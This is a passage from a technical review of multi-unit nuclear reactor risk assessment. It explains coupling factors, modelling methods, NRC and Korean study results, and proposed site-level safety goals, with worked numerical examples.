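The ratio I₂ ÷ I₁ removes the cases in which the initiating event affects only one reactor. The bracket is the chance that the second reactor also suffers core damage. Either the shared failure reaches it, with probability C, or it fails for reasons of its own, with probability P. Subtracting CP avoids counting cases of both kinds twice. With the invented values:

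Mᵢ = 10⁻⁶ × 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.0001 − 0.00002) ≈ 10⁻⁷ per year

If the reactors shared nothing except the initiating event, C would be zero and the result would be 10⁻⁶ × 0.5 × 10⁻⁴, or 5 × 10⁻¹¹. Using a coupling factor of 0.2 makes the result about 2,000 times higher, and choosing 0.1 instead would nearly halve that higher figure.

The factor matters much less when the initiating event is already likely to destroy each reactor. The next table gives the bracket for three values of P. The middle value of P is about what the NRC staff found for a loss of service water.

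| Coupling factor | P = 0.0001 | P = 0.25 | P = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.2001 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In a violent earthquake that gives each reactor a 90% chance of core damage, if the first reactor is damaged, the second has at least a 90% chance of damage too, whatever coupling factor the analyst chooses. Coman and Poghosyan (2018), in *IAEA Project*, therefore treat dependencies as less relevant when an external hazard gives a reactor more than a 50% chance of core damage. After a loss of grid power, by contrast, the second reactor's chance of damage, given damage to the first, depends almost entirely on the coupling factor.

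For each initiating event, the NRC staff examined only the cutsets that made up 95% of the single-reactor core damage frequency. They added up the values of Mᵢ for these cutsets and scaled up the total to allow for the rest. The method therefore assumes that the smaller contributors behave like the larger ones. To reach 95%, the staff needed 335 cutsets for the weakest earthquakes, 50 for loss of service water and one for the strongest earthquakes.

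The equation can also exaggerate the result. In one cutset, a common cause disables the diesel generators, then operators fail to restore power to the plant's systems after the grid returns. The basic method gives this cutset a coupling factor of 0.2, for the generators alone. But the crew at the second reactor also has to make the mistake, which the staff judged to be an independent error with a probability of 5.73%:

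0.2 × 0.0573 ≈ 0.011

The basic factor is about 17 times too high for this cutset. But when the staff made such corrections for all weather-related losses of grid power, the total fell by only about 3%, from 4.47 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.35 × 10⁻⁷ per year of operation at power. The corrections probably made little difference because the largest cutsets did not need them. They were essential for a loss of service water, where all 50 cutsets included a common-cause failure with a factor of 1.0. Without corrections, the staff would have assumed that every such accident at one reactor also happened at the other.

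### Why more reactors mean much more work

With two reactors, core damage can occur at the first, the second or both. Each further reactor doubles the number of possible outcomes, since it can either suffer damage or escape. That makes 2ⁿ outcomes for n reactors, including the one in which they all escape, so the number of damage combinations is:

2ⁿ − 1

Four reactors have 15 possible combinations of one or more reactors, six have 63 and nine have 511. If each of six reactors also has its own fuel pool, there are 12 sources and 4,095 combinations.

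Each combination can also arise in many ways. Cho, Han and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-unit Level 2 probabilistic safety assessment*, consider a reactor with 100 accident sequences that lead to core damage, each of which can then develop in ten ways. One reactor then has 1,000 complete sequences, and six reactors that all suffer core damage have 1,000⁶, or 10¹⁸, combined sequences. A computer that checked a billion a second would need more than 30 years to check them all.

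Analysts therefore look for combinations they can skip. If six identical reactors all depend on one another equally, only the number of damaged cores matters, and the 63 combinations reduce to six. An analyst could then calculate the frequency for one pair and multiply it by 15, the number of possible pairs. But reactors often share more with one neighbour than with the rest of the site, as at Fukushima Daiichi, where the six reactors shared control rooms in pairs. On such a site, only three of the 15 pairs would be closely linked. Multiplying the frequency for a linked pair by 15 would overestimate the frequency of double accidents, and using any other pair would underestimate it.

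### Four ways to build the model

One approach is to link event trees. An event tree starts from an initiating event and branches each time a safety system works or fails. Wherever a branch ends in core damage at the first reactor, the analyst attaches a complete tree for the second, then does the same for each further reactor. Coman and Poghosyan explain that analysts can end the chain as soon as one reactor escapes damage. This saves a lot of calculation, but it leaves out accidents that damage reactors 1 and 3 but not reactor 2. Analysts have to add such cases afterwards, using a similar combination as a guide.

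Another approach is to build one combined fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. The analyst converts all the accident sequences for each reactor into a tree, then joins the trees so that a shared generator is the same item in each. Software can then find every combination, including those that the chain leaves out, but the model takes more effort to build and longer to run. In the IAEA's case study, linked event trees and the combined fault tree gave the same results.

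Tyrväinen and colleagues instead build combinations from single-reactor results. Their method has ten steps, but the main idea is simple. The analyst picks an initiating event and a set of failures that could affect both reactors, enters them as certain in each reactor's own PRA, and reads off the chance of core damage at each. For two reactors, the calculation is:

Multi-unit frequency = initiating event frequency × chance of the shared failures × P₁ × P₂

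Here P₁ and P₂ are the two chances of core damage once the shared failures have happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both reactors lose grid power 0.01 times a year, that a common cause then disables all their generators in two cases out of 10,000, and that each crew fails to restore power in time in one case out of ten:

0.01 × 0.0002 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 2 × 10⁻⁸ per year

This would be wrong if both crews were waiting for the same grid. Failure to recover the grid would then be another shared failure, which the analyst should count only once, and the answer would be ten times higher, at 2 × 10⁻⁷. The method therefore depends on a complete list of shared failures. Tyrväinen and colleagues designed the method to give indicative results with little work, and wrote that it still needed validation using full PRAs.

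The NRC's cutset method is also a shortcut, and it suits a site with two nearly independent reactors. The staff already had the cutsets, had found few dependencies, and were using software with limited capacity for large models. Cooper and Kuritzky add that data on common-cause failures and earthquake damage were too limited to justify a more elaborate method. For six reactors with many shared systems, a combined fault tree would be safer, because an analyst reviewing cutsets one at a time could easily miss some of the ways shared failures overlap.

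### From core damage to releases and harm

For Level 2, analysts have to follow the accident at each reactor through that reactor's containment. Cho and colleagues did this for six identical Korean reactors. They sorted core damage accidents at one reactor into 39 groups by the state of the plant, and calculated the chance that each group would lead to each of 21 containment outcomes. They then applied these chances to the reactors in each multi-unit accident.

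The method is efficient, but the results depend on how often the containments fail for the same reason. Suppose accidents damage both cores at a site once in 10 million years, and each containment has a 40% chance of failing. If the containments fail independently, both fail in 16% of those accidents, or 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ times a year. If a power cut leaves the same valves open at both reactors, as the Seabrook analysts expected, both fail in 40%, or 4 × 10⁻⁸ times a year. Cho and colleagues also assume that reactors do not physically affect one another during a severe accident, but at Fukushima Daiichi they did.

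Higo and Miura propose a way to include such effects. They divide each one into a cause at one reactor, a means of spreading and an effect elsewhere, such as an explosion, flying debris and a cut hose. The chance of the whole chain is the chance of the explosion multiplied by the chance that it cuts the hose. To estimate the latter, they compare the strength of the impact with the strength of whatever it hits, allowing for uncertainty in both. For example, suppose that 70% of explosions throw light debris, 20% moderate debris and 10% heavy debris, and that these cut the hose 5%, 50% and 95% of the time:

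(0.7 × 0.05) + (0.2 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 0.95) = 0.23

Explosions would then cut the hose 23% of the time. The arithmetic is easy, but analysts have to find the percentages. Higo and Miura acknowledge that some would come from simplified models or engineering judgement.

To limit the problem, the NRC staff carried the analysis through to releases and harm for only two kinds of initiating event, weather-related losses of grid power and earthquakes with ground accelerations of 1.1 to 1.5 times gravity. They included the fuel pools only for the earthquakes. In the earthquake scenario, crews have about 10 hours to start adding water to the pools and about 22 hours to start cooling the containments with sprays. Both jobs require the same portable pumps, water tanks and operators.

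For simplicity, Cooper, Kuritzky and their co-authors assumed that both cores are damaged at the same time. They measured harm by individual cancer risk and total radiation dose, and added the harm from the pools to the harm from the two reactors. Adding is reasonable for these measures but would not be for early deaths, as the Seabrook study showed.

### Assumptions that raise or lower the result

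Analysts often describe multi-unit studies as conservative, meaning that they have chosen assumptions likely to overstate the risk. Some common assumptions do the opposite.

| Assumption | Where it appears | Effect on multi-unit frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Shared equipment that can serve one reactor at a time always goes to the same one | Tyrväinen and colleagues | Raises it |
| Any loss of grid power that could affect both reactors does affect both | Tyrväinen and colleagues, as an option | Raises it |
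| Plants lack the portable equipment that operators added after 2011 | The NRC's main case | Raises it for today's plants |
| A common cause matters only if it disables every component in a group at all the affected reactors | Coman and Poghosyan | Lowers it |
| Precautionary shutdowns of neighbouring reactors never lead to an accident | Coman and Poghosyan | Lowers it |
| Accidents begin only at full power | The NRC study | Lowers it |
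| Reactors do not physically affect one another | Cho and colleagues | Lowers it |

Some errors overstate the risk and others understate it, so analysts cannot treat their result as an upper limit just because they used cautious coupling factors. Four problems are especially hard to settle.

**Common-cause failures.** EPRI warns that operating records may contain few common-cause failures from which to estimate probabilities for large groups of components. The NRC staff therefore chose a general factor of 0.2, which they found was higher than the values their software calculated. In the Seabrook data, one of eight past generator failures would have affected both reactors. This suggests a factor of 0.125, but with so few events the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.003 to 0.53. In the worked example, that range would give an answer between 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ and 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ per year. A factor of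 zero would be hard to defend, because Coman and Poghosyan cite research at the University of Maryland in which a significant fraction of recorded common-cause failures involved components at different reactors.

For earthquakes, analysts usually assume that two components either always fail together or fail independently. Coman and Poghosyan would assume that components fail together if they are essentially identical, face the same way, and stand on the same level of identical buildings that receive the same shaking. For cases in between, they suggest a "split fraction", which gives part of the weight to each assumption. Suppose an earthquake has a 10% chance of breaking a component at each of two reactors. The chance that it breaks both is 10% if they always fail together and 1% if they fail independently. Giving the two assumptions equal weight yields 5.5%.

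Assuming that components always fail together is cautious for multi-unit accidents but not for the site core damage frequency, which falls as the overlap between reactors increases. The NRC staff judged from preliminary calculations that this assumption, called complete correlation, did not greatly exaggerate their multi-unit result. One likely reason is that the strongest earthquakes would probably damage both reactors anyway.

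**People.** Experts at a 2014 workshop in Canada thought human actions and organisational links were arguably the most important challenge in multi-unit analysis, according to Kim and colleagues. Coman and Poghosyan advise analysts to assume some dependence whenever the same person makes decisions or carries out work for more than one reactor. They also advise considering stress, and whether radiation from one reactor would block access to another or force crews to wear protective clothing and change shifts more often.

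For a first estimate, the IAEA suggests assuming the worst course of events at the damaged reactor, which may mean assuming that crews at the other reactors accomplish nothing outside the control room. That probably overstates the risk. The NRC staff may have understated it by treating some errors by the two crews as independent. Suppose both crews received the same bad advice, so that a mistake by one gave the other a 50% chance of making it too. In the cutset with the 5.73% operator error, the coupling factor would then rise from about 0.011 to 0.1.

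**Timing.** Most single-reactor PRAs cover the first 24 hours of an accident. Tyrväinen and colleagues think multi-unit studies may need to cover longer, because crews may run short of shared supplies later, but they are unsure how to extend the calculation. At Fukushima Daiichi, a 24-hour analysis could have counted Unit 2 as a success, since its pump kept running for almost three days. Assuming instead that all the cores melt at once may overstate early deaths by combining the releases, and it leaves out the chance that an accident at one reactor will make a later one at its neighbour more likely.

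### Guidance and standards

Under the IAEA's safety requirements, designers must take account of hazards that could affect several or all of the units on a site at once. The IAEA revised its main guide to Level 1 analysis, *Development and Application of Level 1 Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, to cover multi-unit sites and fuel pools. The more detailed 2023 instructions have less authority because they represent expert opinion, not a consensus of the agency's member states.

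The United States has no finished standard for multi-unit PRAs of its existing reactors. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society drafted an appendix on the subject for their PRA standard, but never approved it. According to the IAEA, they used the draft in writing a trial-use standard for advanced reactors not cooled by ordinary water. In July 2026, Cooper and Kuritzky reported that a joint committee of the two societies was still developing a multi-unit standard for existing light-water reactors, limited to accidents that begin at power.

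In the NRC study, Cooper and colleagues caution readers not to take the use of a method as an endorsement of it for regulatory purposes. An operator trying to show that an existing American site met a limit on multi-unit accidents could follow published guidance, but the NRC would have no approved multi-unit standard for judging the result.

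## From 2012: what multi-unit assessments have found

The NRC staff began their study of a two-reactor site in 2012, after the Commission ordered it in September 2011. The American Nuclear Society (ANS) says the study updates work done more than 30 years ago. Cooper and Kuritzky note that earlier NRC studies, including a major one in 1990, left out multi-unit accidents, fuel pools and dry storage casks. According to an NRC summary, the staff also wanted to find out whether new Level 3 PRAs were feasible and what they would cost. The order came six months after the Fukushima accident, but these reasons would have applied without it.

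The operator volunteered information about its plant, which has two nearly identical pressurized water reactors, two connected fuel pools and a store of dry casks. For a single reactor at power, the staff studied equipment failures, floods, fires, earthquakes and high winds. They calculated how often each relevant hazard would damage both cores, but estimated the releases and harm from only a few of those accidents. The main results are for the plant as it was in 2012. The staff included later improvements, such as portable equipment and better pump seals, only in a separate sensitivity case.

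### Which hazards damage both reactors

The table groups the results that Cooper and colleagues published in 2025. Frequencies are core damage accidents per million years of operation at power.

| Initiating event | At one reactor | At both reactors | Share of one reactor's accidents that damage both | Share of all double accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires | 52.4 | 0.3 | 0.6% | 2% |
| Loss of grid power | 39.6 | 1.8 | 5% | 14% |
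| High winds | 13.8 | 0.8 | 6% | 6% |
| Earthquakes | 10.8 | 6.9 | 63% | 53% |
| Loss of service water | 8.8 | 3.2 | 37% | 25% |
| Total | 125 | 13 | 10% | 100% |

Fires cause 42% of the core damage at one reactor but only 2% of double accidents, while earthquakes cause 9% of the core damage at one reactor and more than half of double accidents. An operator with only a single-reactor PRA would reasonably work on fires first, but that would do almost nothing to prevent a double accident.

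The total for one reactor is the sum of the rows, so it appears to leave out events that disturb only one reactor, such as pipe breaks. If so, the true share of accidents that damage both reactors is slightly below 10%.

If an earthquake damages at least one core, the chance that it damages both rises with the strength of the shaking, from 6% at ground accelerations of 0.1 to 0.3 times gravity to 51% at 0.5 to 0.7 and 98% at 1.1 to 1.5. The site can expect shaking above 0.7 times gravity only about once in 50,000 years, but such earthquakes cause 45% of its double accidents. In the strongest earthquakes, both cores are damaged mainly because the same structures and equipment break at both reactors. Nearly all double accidents that follow a loss of grid power involve a common-cause failure, such as one that disables the diesel generators at both reactors.

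The staff describe the large contribution from losses of service water as perhaps unexpected. It is large partly because they assigned a coupling factor of 1.0 to common-cause failures of the service water pumps. Without service water for cooling, the seals on the reactor coolant pumps may leak, and the core can lose its water.

New seals reduce double accidents from this cause by 94% in the sensitivity case. Portable equipment and the other changes reduce double accidents from losses of grid power by about 86% and from high winds by 71%. The total frequency of double accidents falls by half, from 13 to 6.5 per million years. But double accidents from earthquakes fall by only 17%, because a portable pump is little help if the building around the reactor has collapsed. Earthquakes then account for more than 85% of the total.

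### When reactors and fuel pools release together

The next table compares the risks the staff calculated for different parts of the site. The cancer column gives the average yearly risk of a fatal cancer for people within 10 miles. The last column gives the expected yearly dose to everyone within 50 miles, in person-rem (the same unit as man-rem).

| Accident | Releases per year | Cancer risk per year | Total dose per year |
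|---|---|---|---|
| One reactor at power, all hazards | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 27 |
| Fuel pools alone, all hazards | 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.52 |
| Both reactors, weather-related loss of grid power | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.14 |
| Both reactors, earthquake of 1.1 to 1.5 times gravity | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.94 |
| Both reactors and the pools, same earthquake | 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.041 |

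By this estimate, both reactors and the pools would release radioactive material together about once in 32 million years. The staff chose two of the ten combinations of containment outcomes they had calculated for this earthquake, which together had a frequency of 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ per year. They multiplied this by the chance that the earthquake would make a pool leak and by the fraction of the operating cycle they had chosen to study:

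8.2 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.105 × 0.36 = 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ per year

The result is conservative in assuming that crews would not refill the leaking pools in time, but it covers only part of the risk. Both reactors run at power, with the pools in their normal state, for about 82% of the cycle. If the same chance of a leak applied throughout that time and to every double core damage accident in this earthquake, the frequency would be about five times higher. Other earthquakes would add to it.

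In the cases studied, including the pools raised the total dose to between 1.6 and 4 times the dose from the two reactors alone. The highest figures are for an accident soon after refuelling, when the pools hold fuel that has just come out of a reactor.

Cooper and colleagues also summarise a 2014 EPRI pilot study of one reactor and its pool. The estimated frequency of earthquake damage to fuel in the pool was about 9 × 10⁻⁷ per year, and about 16% of that came from the effects of a severe accident at the reactor. The NRC staff did not model in detail how accidents could spread between the reactors and the pools.

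The table's figure of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ double releases a year cannot be right, because the earthquake that causes them occurs only 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ times a year. The staff knew about this error, which comes from the way their software combines overlapping accident sequences. Suppose that either of two faults can damage the core, each with a 50% chance, and that a containment valve also has a 50% chance of closing. The chance of core damage with the valve closed is 0.75 × 0.5, or 37.5%. The software treats "first fault, valve closed" and "second fault, valve closed" as independent and gets 1 − 0.75 × 0.75, or about 44%. It makes the same error when the valve stays open. The staff reduced the problem but could not remove it. Scaling the releases down to the frequency of double core damage would lower that row of the table by about 30%.

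The staff never calculated the total risk of the site. Cooper, Kuritzky and their co-authors explain that they lacked some of the inputs, such as those for accidents at one reactor and both pools, and that a total would not provide new insights. A total may indeed offer nothing new to an engineer looking for weaknesses, but a regulator would need it to compare the site with a goal.

### Six reactors on a Korean site

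Cho and colleagues studied six identical OPR1000 reactors, a Korean pressurized water design, all at full power. They published the shares of accidents that damaged one core, two cores, and so on, but no total frequency for the site.

| Cores damaged | Loss of the heat sink | Loss of grid power | Tsunami | Earthquake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 98.0% | 92.1% | 41.6% | 48.6% |
| Two | 1.6% | 7.1% | 0.6% | 17.7% |
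| Three to five | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.9% | 23.1% |
| Six | Negligible | Negligible | 55.9% | 10.6% |
| Average number damaged | 1.02 | 1.09 | 3.9 | 2.4 |

When all six reactors lose grid power or their heat sink (the sea or other body of water that carries away the plant's heat), nearly every resulting accident damages only one core. Tsunami accidents usually damage either one core or all six, because the analysts assumed that a wave higher than the plant's yard, which is at 10 metres, would wreck the same building at every reactor. Lower waves almost never damage more than one core.

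Simple addition overstates the number of accidents because it counts each accident once for every core damaged. The bottom row, calculated from the others, shows that it overstates the number by 9% for losses of grid power, by a factor of 2.4 for earthquakes, and by a factor of 3.9 for tsunamis.

The largest accidents were also the most likely to cause a large early release. When an earthquake damaged one core, the chance of such a release was 4.5%. When it damaged all six, the chance that at least one reactor had such a release was 81%. This is partly because any of the six containments could fail, and partly because earthquakes strong enough to damage six cores also tend to break the valves that seal containments. As a result, accidents that damaged all six cores made up 10.6% of earthquake accidents but about 43% of those with a large early release.

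### An upper limit from single-reactor results

Stutzke (2014), in *Scoping Estimates of Multiunit Accident Risk*, looked for a limit on site risk that analysts could calculate without a multi-unit PRA. Martin Stutzke, who worked at the NRC, divided one reactor's risk into two parts. Let C be its risk from events such as earthquakes that strike every reactor on the site, and S its risk from events that begin at one reactor. For n identical reactors:

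Site risk ≤ nC + n²S

Adding the separate PRA results is enough for an earthquake, because each reactor's PRA already includes the harm from damage to that reactor. But for an event that begins at one reactor, the PRA leaves out any harm from damage to neighbouring reactors. Such an event can begin at any of the n reactors and at worst damages all n, so the site's risk from these events can be up to n × n times the risk calculated for one reactor.

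The limit also covers events that start at one reactor and damage only its neighbours. Stutzke argued that these are less likely than events that damage the first reactor as well, because they have to spread before they cause any damage. He applied the formula to two American plants with two reactors each, using results from about 1990 for an individual's yearly risk of death.

| Plant and type of death | Earthquakes (C) | Events at one reactor (S) | Upper limit for the site |
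|---|---|---|---|
| Peach Bottom, early death | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Peach Bottom, cancer | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Surry, early death | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Surry, cancer | 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁸ |

Earthquakes account for most of the risk in every row, so the limit is close to twice the risk of one reactor. The largest difference is for early deaths at Surry, where the limit is 9% higher than the doubled risk of 3.9 × 10⁻⁷. The limit would be far less useful at a site with eight reactors and little earthquake risk, where it could be up to eight times the simple sum.

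The formula also assumes that a double release does exactly twice the harm of a single one. Stutzke thought this was cautious because, in informal NRC calculations, doubling a release less than doubled the harm to health. But the Seabrook analysts had found the opposite for early deaths. If every earthquake that damaged one Peach Bottom reactor also damaged the other, and a double release raised a neighbour's risk of early death fivefold instead of twofold, the site's risk would be 8 × 10⁻⁶, two and a half times the supposed upper limit.

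### How much the harm grows

The NRC staff tested this assumption by simulating 25 pairs of releases. They compared the harm from each pair with the sum of the harm from the two releases occurring separately. The table gives the harm from four pairs of identical releases after a normal evacuation, as a percentage of that sum.

| Release at both reactors | Cancer risk | Total dose | Economic cost | Risk of early death |
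|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails late from pressure | 65% | 85% | 128% | None |
| Burning gas breaks the containment | 60% | 75% | 102% | None |
| Containment was never sealed | 60% | 78% | 130% | None |
| Heat bursts steam generator tubes | 60% | 72% | 83% | 3,600% |

Cancer risk grows proportionally less than the release because authorities limit people's doses by keeping them away from heavily contaminated land. These measures also cost money, and some simultaneous accidents at two reactors cost more than two separate accidents.

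Early deaths grow much faster, but only when both reactors have the same severe release at the same time. If burst tubes lead to a release, gas can escape through the steam system without passing through the containment. When the reactors do not have the same severe release at the same time, the first accident may even protect people from the second. In one simulation, a release that would have caused some early deaths on its own caused none because an accident at the other reactor had already prompted an evacuation. This is plausible, but it assumes that an emergency at two reactors would not slow the evacuation.

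At this site, the largest release below the NRC's threshold for a large release was about a fifth of that threshold, so two such releases could not add up to a large one. Cooper and colleagues warn that smaller releases may add up to a large one at plants with many reactors, where six of that size would exceed the threshold.

### Whether site risk is close to the sum

Adding the two reactors' risks gives a good estimate of cancer risk at the NRC's two-reactor site. Doubling the figure for one reactor at power gives 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ per year, about 6% of the 2 × 10⁻⁶ that the health objective allowed in the earlier example. A rough check assumes that all double accidents resemble one in which pressure breaks one containment and burning gas breaks the other. Each would then do about 30% less harm than two separate accidents, and the sum would overstate the site's cancer risk by about 4%. The evidence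 so far does not support the NRC's expectation, in early planning slides, that links between the reactors and other sources would dominate the site's risk.

The sum is much less reliable for early deaths, and for the number of accidents at a large site exposed to earthquakes or tsunamis.

The studies can be compared by the share of a site's core damage accidents that damage two or more cores. Across all the hazards studied, this share was about 7% at Seabrook and 5.5% at the NRC's site. For losses of grid power that affect every reactor, it was 5% at the NRC's site and 8% at the Korean one, and for earthquakes it was 47% and 51%.

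The similar earthquake figures are partly a coincidence. The Korean site has six reactors, which makes an earthquake much more likely to damage at least two. But Cho and colleagues assumed a correlation of only 0.3 between earthquake damage at different reactors, whereas the NRC staff mostly assumed that similar equipment would fail together. If each group had used the other's assumption, the Korean share would have been higher and the American share lower.

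### How much depends on the coupling factors

Cooper and colleagues calculated how often double accidents would occur in two cases, one where the two reactors were completely independent after the initiating event and one where damage to either reactor always meant damage to the other. They did this for losses of grid power, losses of service water and high winds. The table also applies the same formulas to earthquakes, and leaves fires unchanged. Frequencies are again per million years at power.

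| Initiating event | No coupling | NRC estimate | Complete coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of grid power | 0.03 | 1.8 | 17.7 |
| Loss of service water | 2.2 | 3.2 | 8.7 |
| High winds | 0.1 | 0.8 | 13.8 |
| Earthquakes | 3.5 | 6.9 | 10.8 |
| Fires | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| All double accidents | 6 | 13 | 51 |
| All core damage accidents on the site | 245 | 238 | 200 |

Across this range, the frequency of double accidents changes by a factor of eight, but the site core damage frequency by only about a fifth. An analyst can therefore estimate how often this site would have an accident without knowing much about coupling, but not how often an accident would involve both reactors.

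Even with no coupling, about half of the NRC's estimate remains, nearly all of it from earthquakes and losses of service water.

The specialist in charge of the wind analysis judged that wind damage at one reactor should not make similar damage at the other more likely. The staff usually assumed the opposite for earthquakes. If wind damage always occurred at both reactors, the total frequency of accidents involving both would rise from 13 to 26 per million years. That is an extreme case, since a tornado can hit one building and miss the next, but a hurricane would expose both reactors to similar winds.

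### What the studies leave out

None of these studies includes a multi-unit PRA for accidents that begin while a reactor is shut down. At the site the NRC studied, one of the two reactors is shut down for about 11% of the operating cycle. The staff did study shutdown accidents at one reactor, but left out earthquakes, fires and high winds. Their 2025 estimate of the release frequency was 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per year, and their 2026 estimate was 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ per year. With the later figure, the cancer risk from shutdown accidents is more than a fifth of the risk at power, even without those hazards. Shutdowns also contribute a large part of the risk from the fuel pools.

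The treatment of long accidents is another weakness. In the NRC's combined earthquake scenario, some releases begin more than six days after the earthquake, yet the staff assumed that the accident at one reactor would not affect the accident at the other. If both crews need the same water tank, both can also succeed in the model when there is only enough water for one. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest estimating its effect, but they did not do so. They also did not calculate the uncertainty in the double release frequencies.

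The NRC, Korean and Stutzke studies treat the reactors on a site as identical or nearly so. Stutzke gives the example of two reactors that each have two diesel generators and share a fifth. The site appears to have six generators if the PRA for each reactor counts the shared one as available, and four if neither does. He also warns that his method is inadequate for neighbouring plants such as Hope Creek and Salem, where an accident could spread between reactors of different designs.

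## From 2012: proposals and rules for site-level goals

A multi-unit risk assessment estimates how often a site will have an accident and how many reactors it would involve, but few countries have a limit to compare the results with. Tyrväinen and colleagues wrote that analysts had not agreed on standard measures because single-reactor criteria are hard to apply to a site with several reactors. A regulator could define a site goal in at least five ways, and the same site can meet the goal under some definitions and miss it under others.

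### Five goals applied to one site

An invented site has four identical reactors in an earthquake zone. Each has a core damage frequency of 4 × 10⁻⁵ per year, and half of the accidents at any one reactor damage all four. The operator then separates the reactors' equipment and varies its design. Each reactor is still as likely to have an accident, but accidents at all four together are now rare. The table gives frequencies per million site-years.

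| Cores damaged in an accident | Before separation | After separation |
|---|---|---|
| One | 70 | 134 |
| Two | 5 | 5 |
| Four | 20 | 4 |
| All accidents | 95 | 143 |
| Total cores damaged | 160 | 160 |

The next table applies five goals to the site. The first three use the familiar 10⁻⁴, and the limit on multi-unit accidents is invented. The last is the US objective for early deaths, about 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year, applied here to the whole site.

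| Goal | Limit | Before separation | After separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One limit for the whole site | 10⁻⁴ accidents per site-year | 9.5 × 10⁻⁵: passes | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴: fails |
| The reactor limit multiplied by four | 4 × 10⁻⁴ accidents per site-year | 9.5 × 10⁻⁵: passes | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴: passes |
| A fixed limit divided among the four | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ accidents per reactor-year | 4 × 10⁻⁵: fails | 4 × 10⁻⁵: fails |
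| A limit on multi-unit accidents | 10⁻⁵ accidents per site-year | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵: fails | 9 × 10⁻⁶: passes |
| A limit on a neighbour's risk of early death | 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year | 6 × 10⁻⁷: fails | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷: passes |

For the last row, assume that an accident gives a person living nearby a 0.1% chance of early death if it damages one core, 0.5% if it damages two and 2.5% if it damages four. The chance rises fivefold each time the release doubles, as it did in one of the Seabrook cases. Before separation, the neighbour's risk is:

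(70 × 0.001 + 5 × 0.005 + 20 × 0.025) ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁷ per year

Separating the equipment more than halves this risk, but the site then exceeds the limit on all accidents, because a larger number of one-core accidents replaces most of the four-core accidents. A regulator who relied on that limit alone would give the operator a reason to leave the reactors dependent on one another.

Multiplying the reactor limit by four avoids this problem but adds nothing to the existing goals. The site core damage frequency cannot exceed the sum of the reactors' own frequencies, so a site always passes if each reactor meets 10⁻⁴. Dividing a fixed limit among the reactors is much stricter, but the separation does not affect the result because it leaves each reactor's own frequency unchanged.

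The limit on multi-unit accidents does reward the separation. On its own, though, it would allow any number of one-core accidents, so a regulator would need to keep the per-reactor limit as well. The multi-unit limit also counts an accident at two reactors the same as an accident at four.

The limit on early deaths accounts for both the number and size of accidents, but only if analysts model the combined releases. If they instead added the risks from four separate PRAs, they would get 160 × 0.001 ÷ 1,000,000, or 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ per year, and the site would pass both before and after the separation.

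A limit on released activity would need less work, because analysts could stop at Level 2. Canada, Finland, Japan, South Korea and Romania all use 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137 (100 trillion radioactive decays per second) as a threshold for a large release. If an earthquake caused each of four reactors to release 30 terabecquerels, four separate PRAs would count no large release, even though the site released 120 terabecquerels in total. Tyrväinen and colleagues see no point in classifying large releases by how many reactors contributed, since a release is large whatever its sources.

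### What authorities do

The threshold comes from *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026), which summarises a survey of more than 20 regulators and technical organisations. Every numerical limit or objective for core damage in the survey is per reactor-year. The usual figure is 10⁻⁵, though many countries accept 10⁻⁴ for existing plants. Regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no numerical criteria.

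Only four countries in the survey have criteria for harm outside the plant: the Netherlands, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The table compares three of them with examples of reactor limits elsewhere.

| Country | Measure | Figure per year | Counted for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Risk of death for one person | 10⁻⁴ upper level, 10⁻⁶ lower level | Site | Target that guides the regulator's decisions |
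| United Kingdom | Accidents that kill 100 or more people | 10⁻⁵ upper level, 10⁻⁷ lower level | Site | Target that guides the regulator's decisions |
| South Korea | Risk of early death and of cancer death for one person | 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ | Each reactor | Regulator's criterion |
| United States | Risk of early death and of cancer death for one person | 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ | Each reactor | Objective |
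| Canada, new plants | Core damage and large release | 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ | Each reactor | Objective |
| Switzerland, existing plants | Core damage | 10⁻⁴ | Each reactor | Limit in law |

The United Kingdom comes closest to having a site goal. Its Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) considers risks above the upper level unacceptable, and its inspectors generally stop asking for improvements once risks fall below the lower level. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, keeps the same figures but renames the lower level the "regulatory focus level", which inspectors are not to treat as a target.

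Suppose that on the invented site only the four-core accidents killed 100 or more people, either at once or through later cancers. Before the separation, such accidents would happen 2 × 10⁻⁵ times a year, twice the British upper level. Afterwards they would happen 4 × 10⁻⁶ times a year, below the upper level but still often enough for inspectors to look for improvements. The separation therefore improves the site's result against the British figure, although that figure does not refer to multi-unit accidents.

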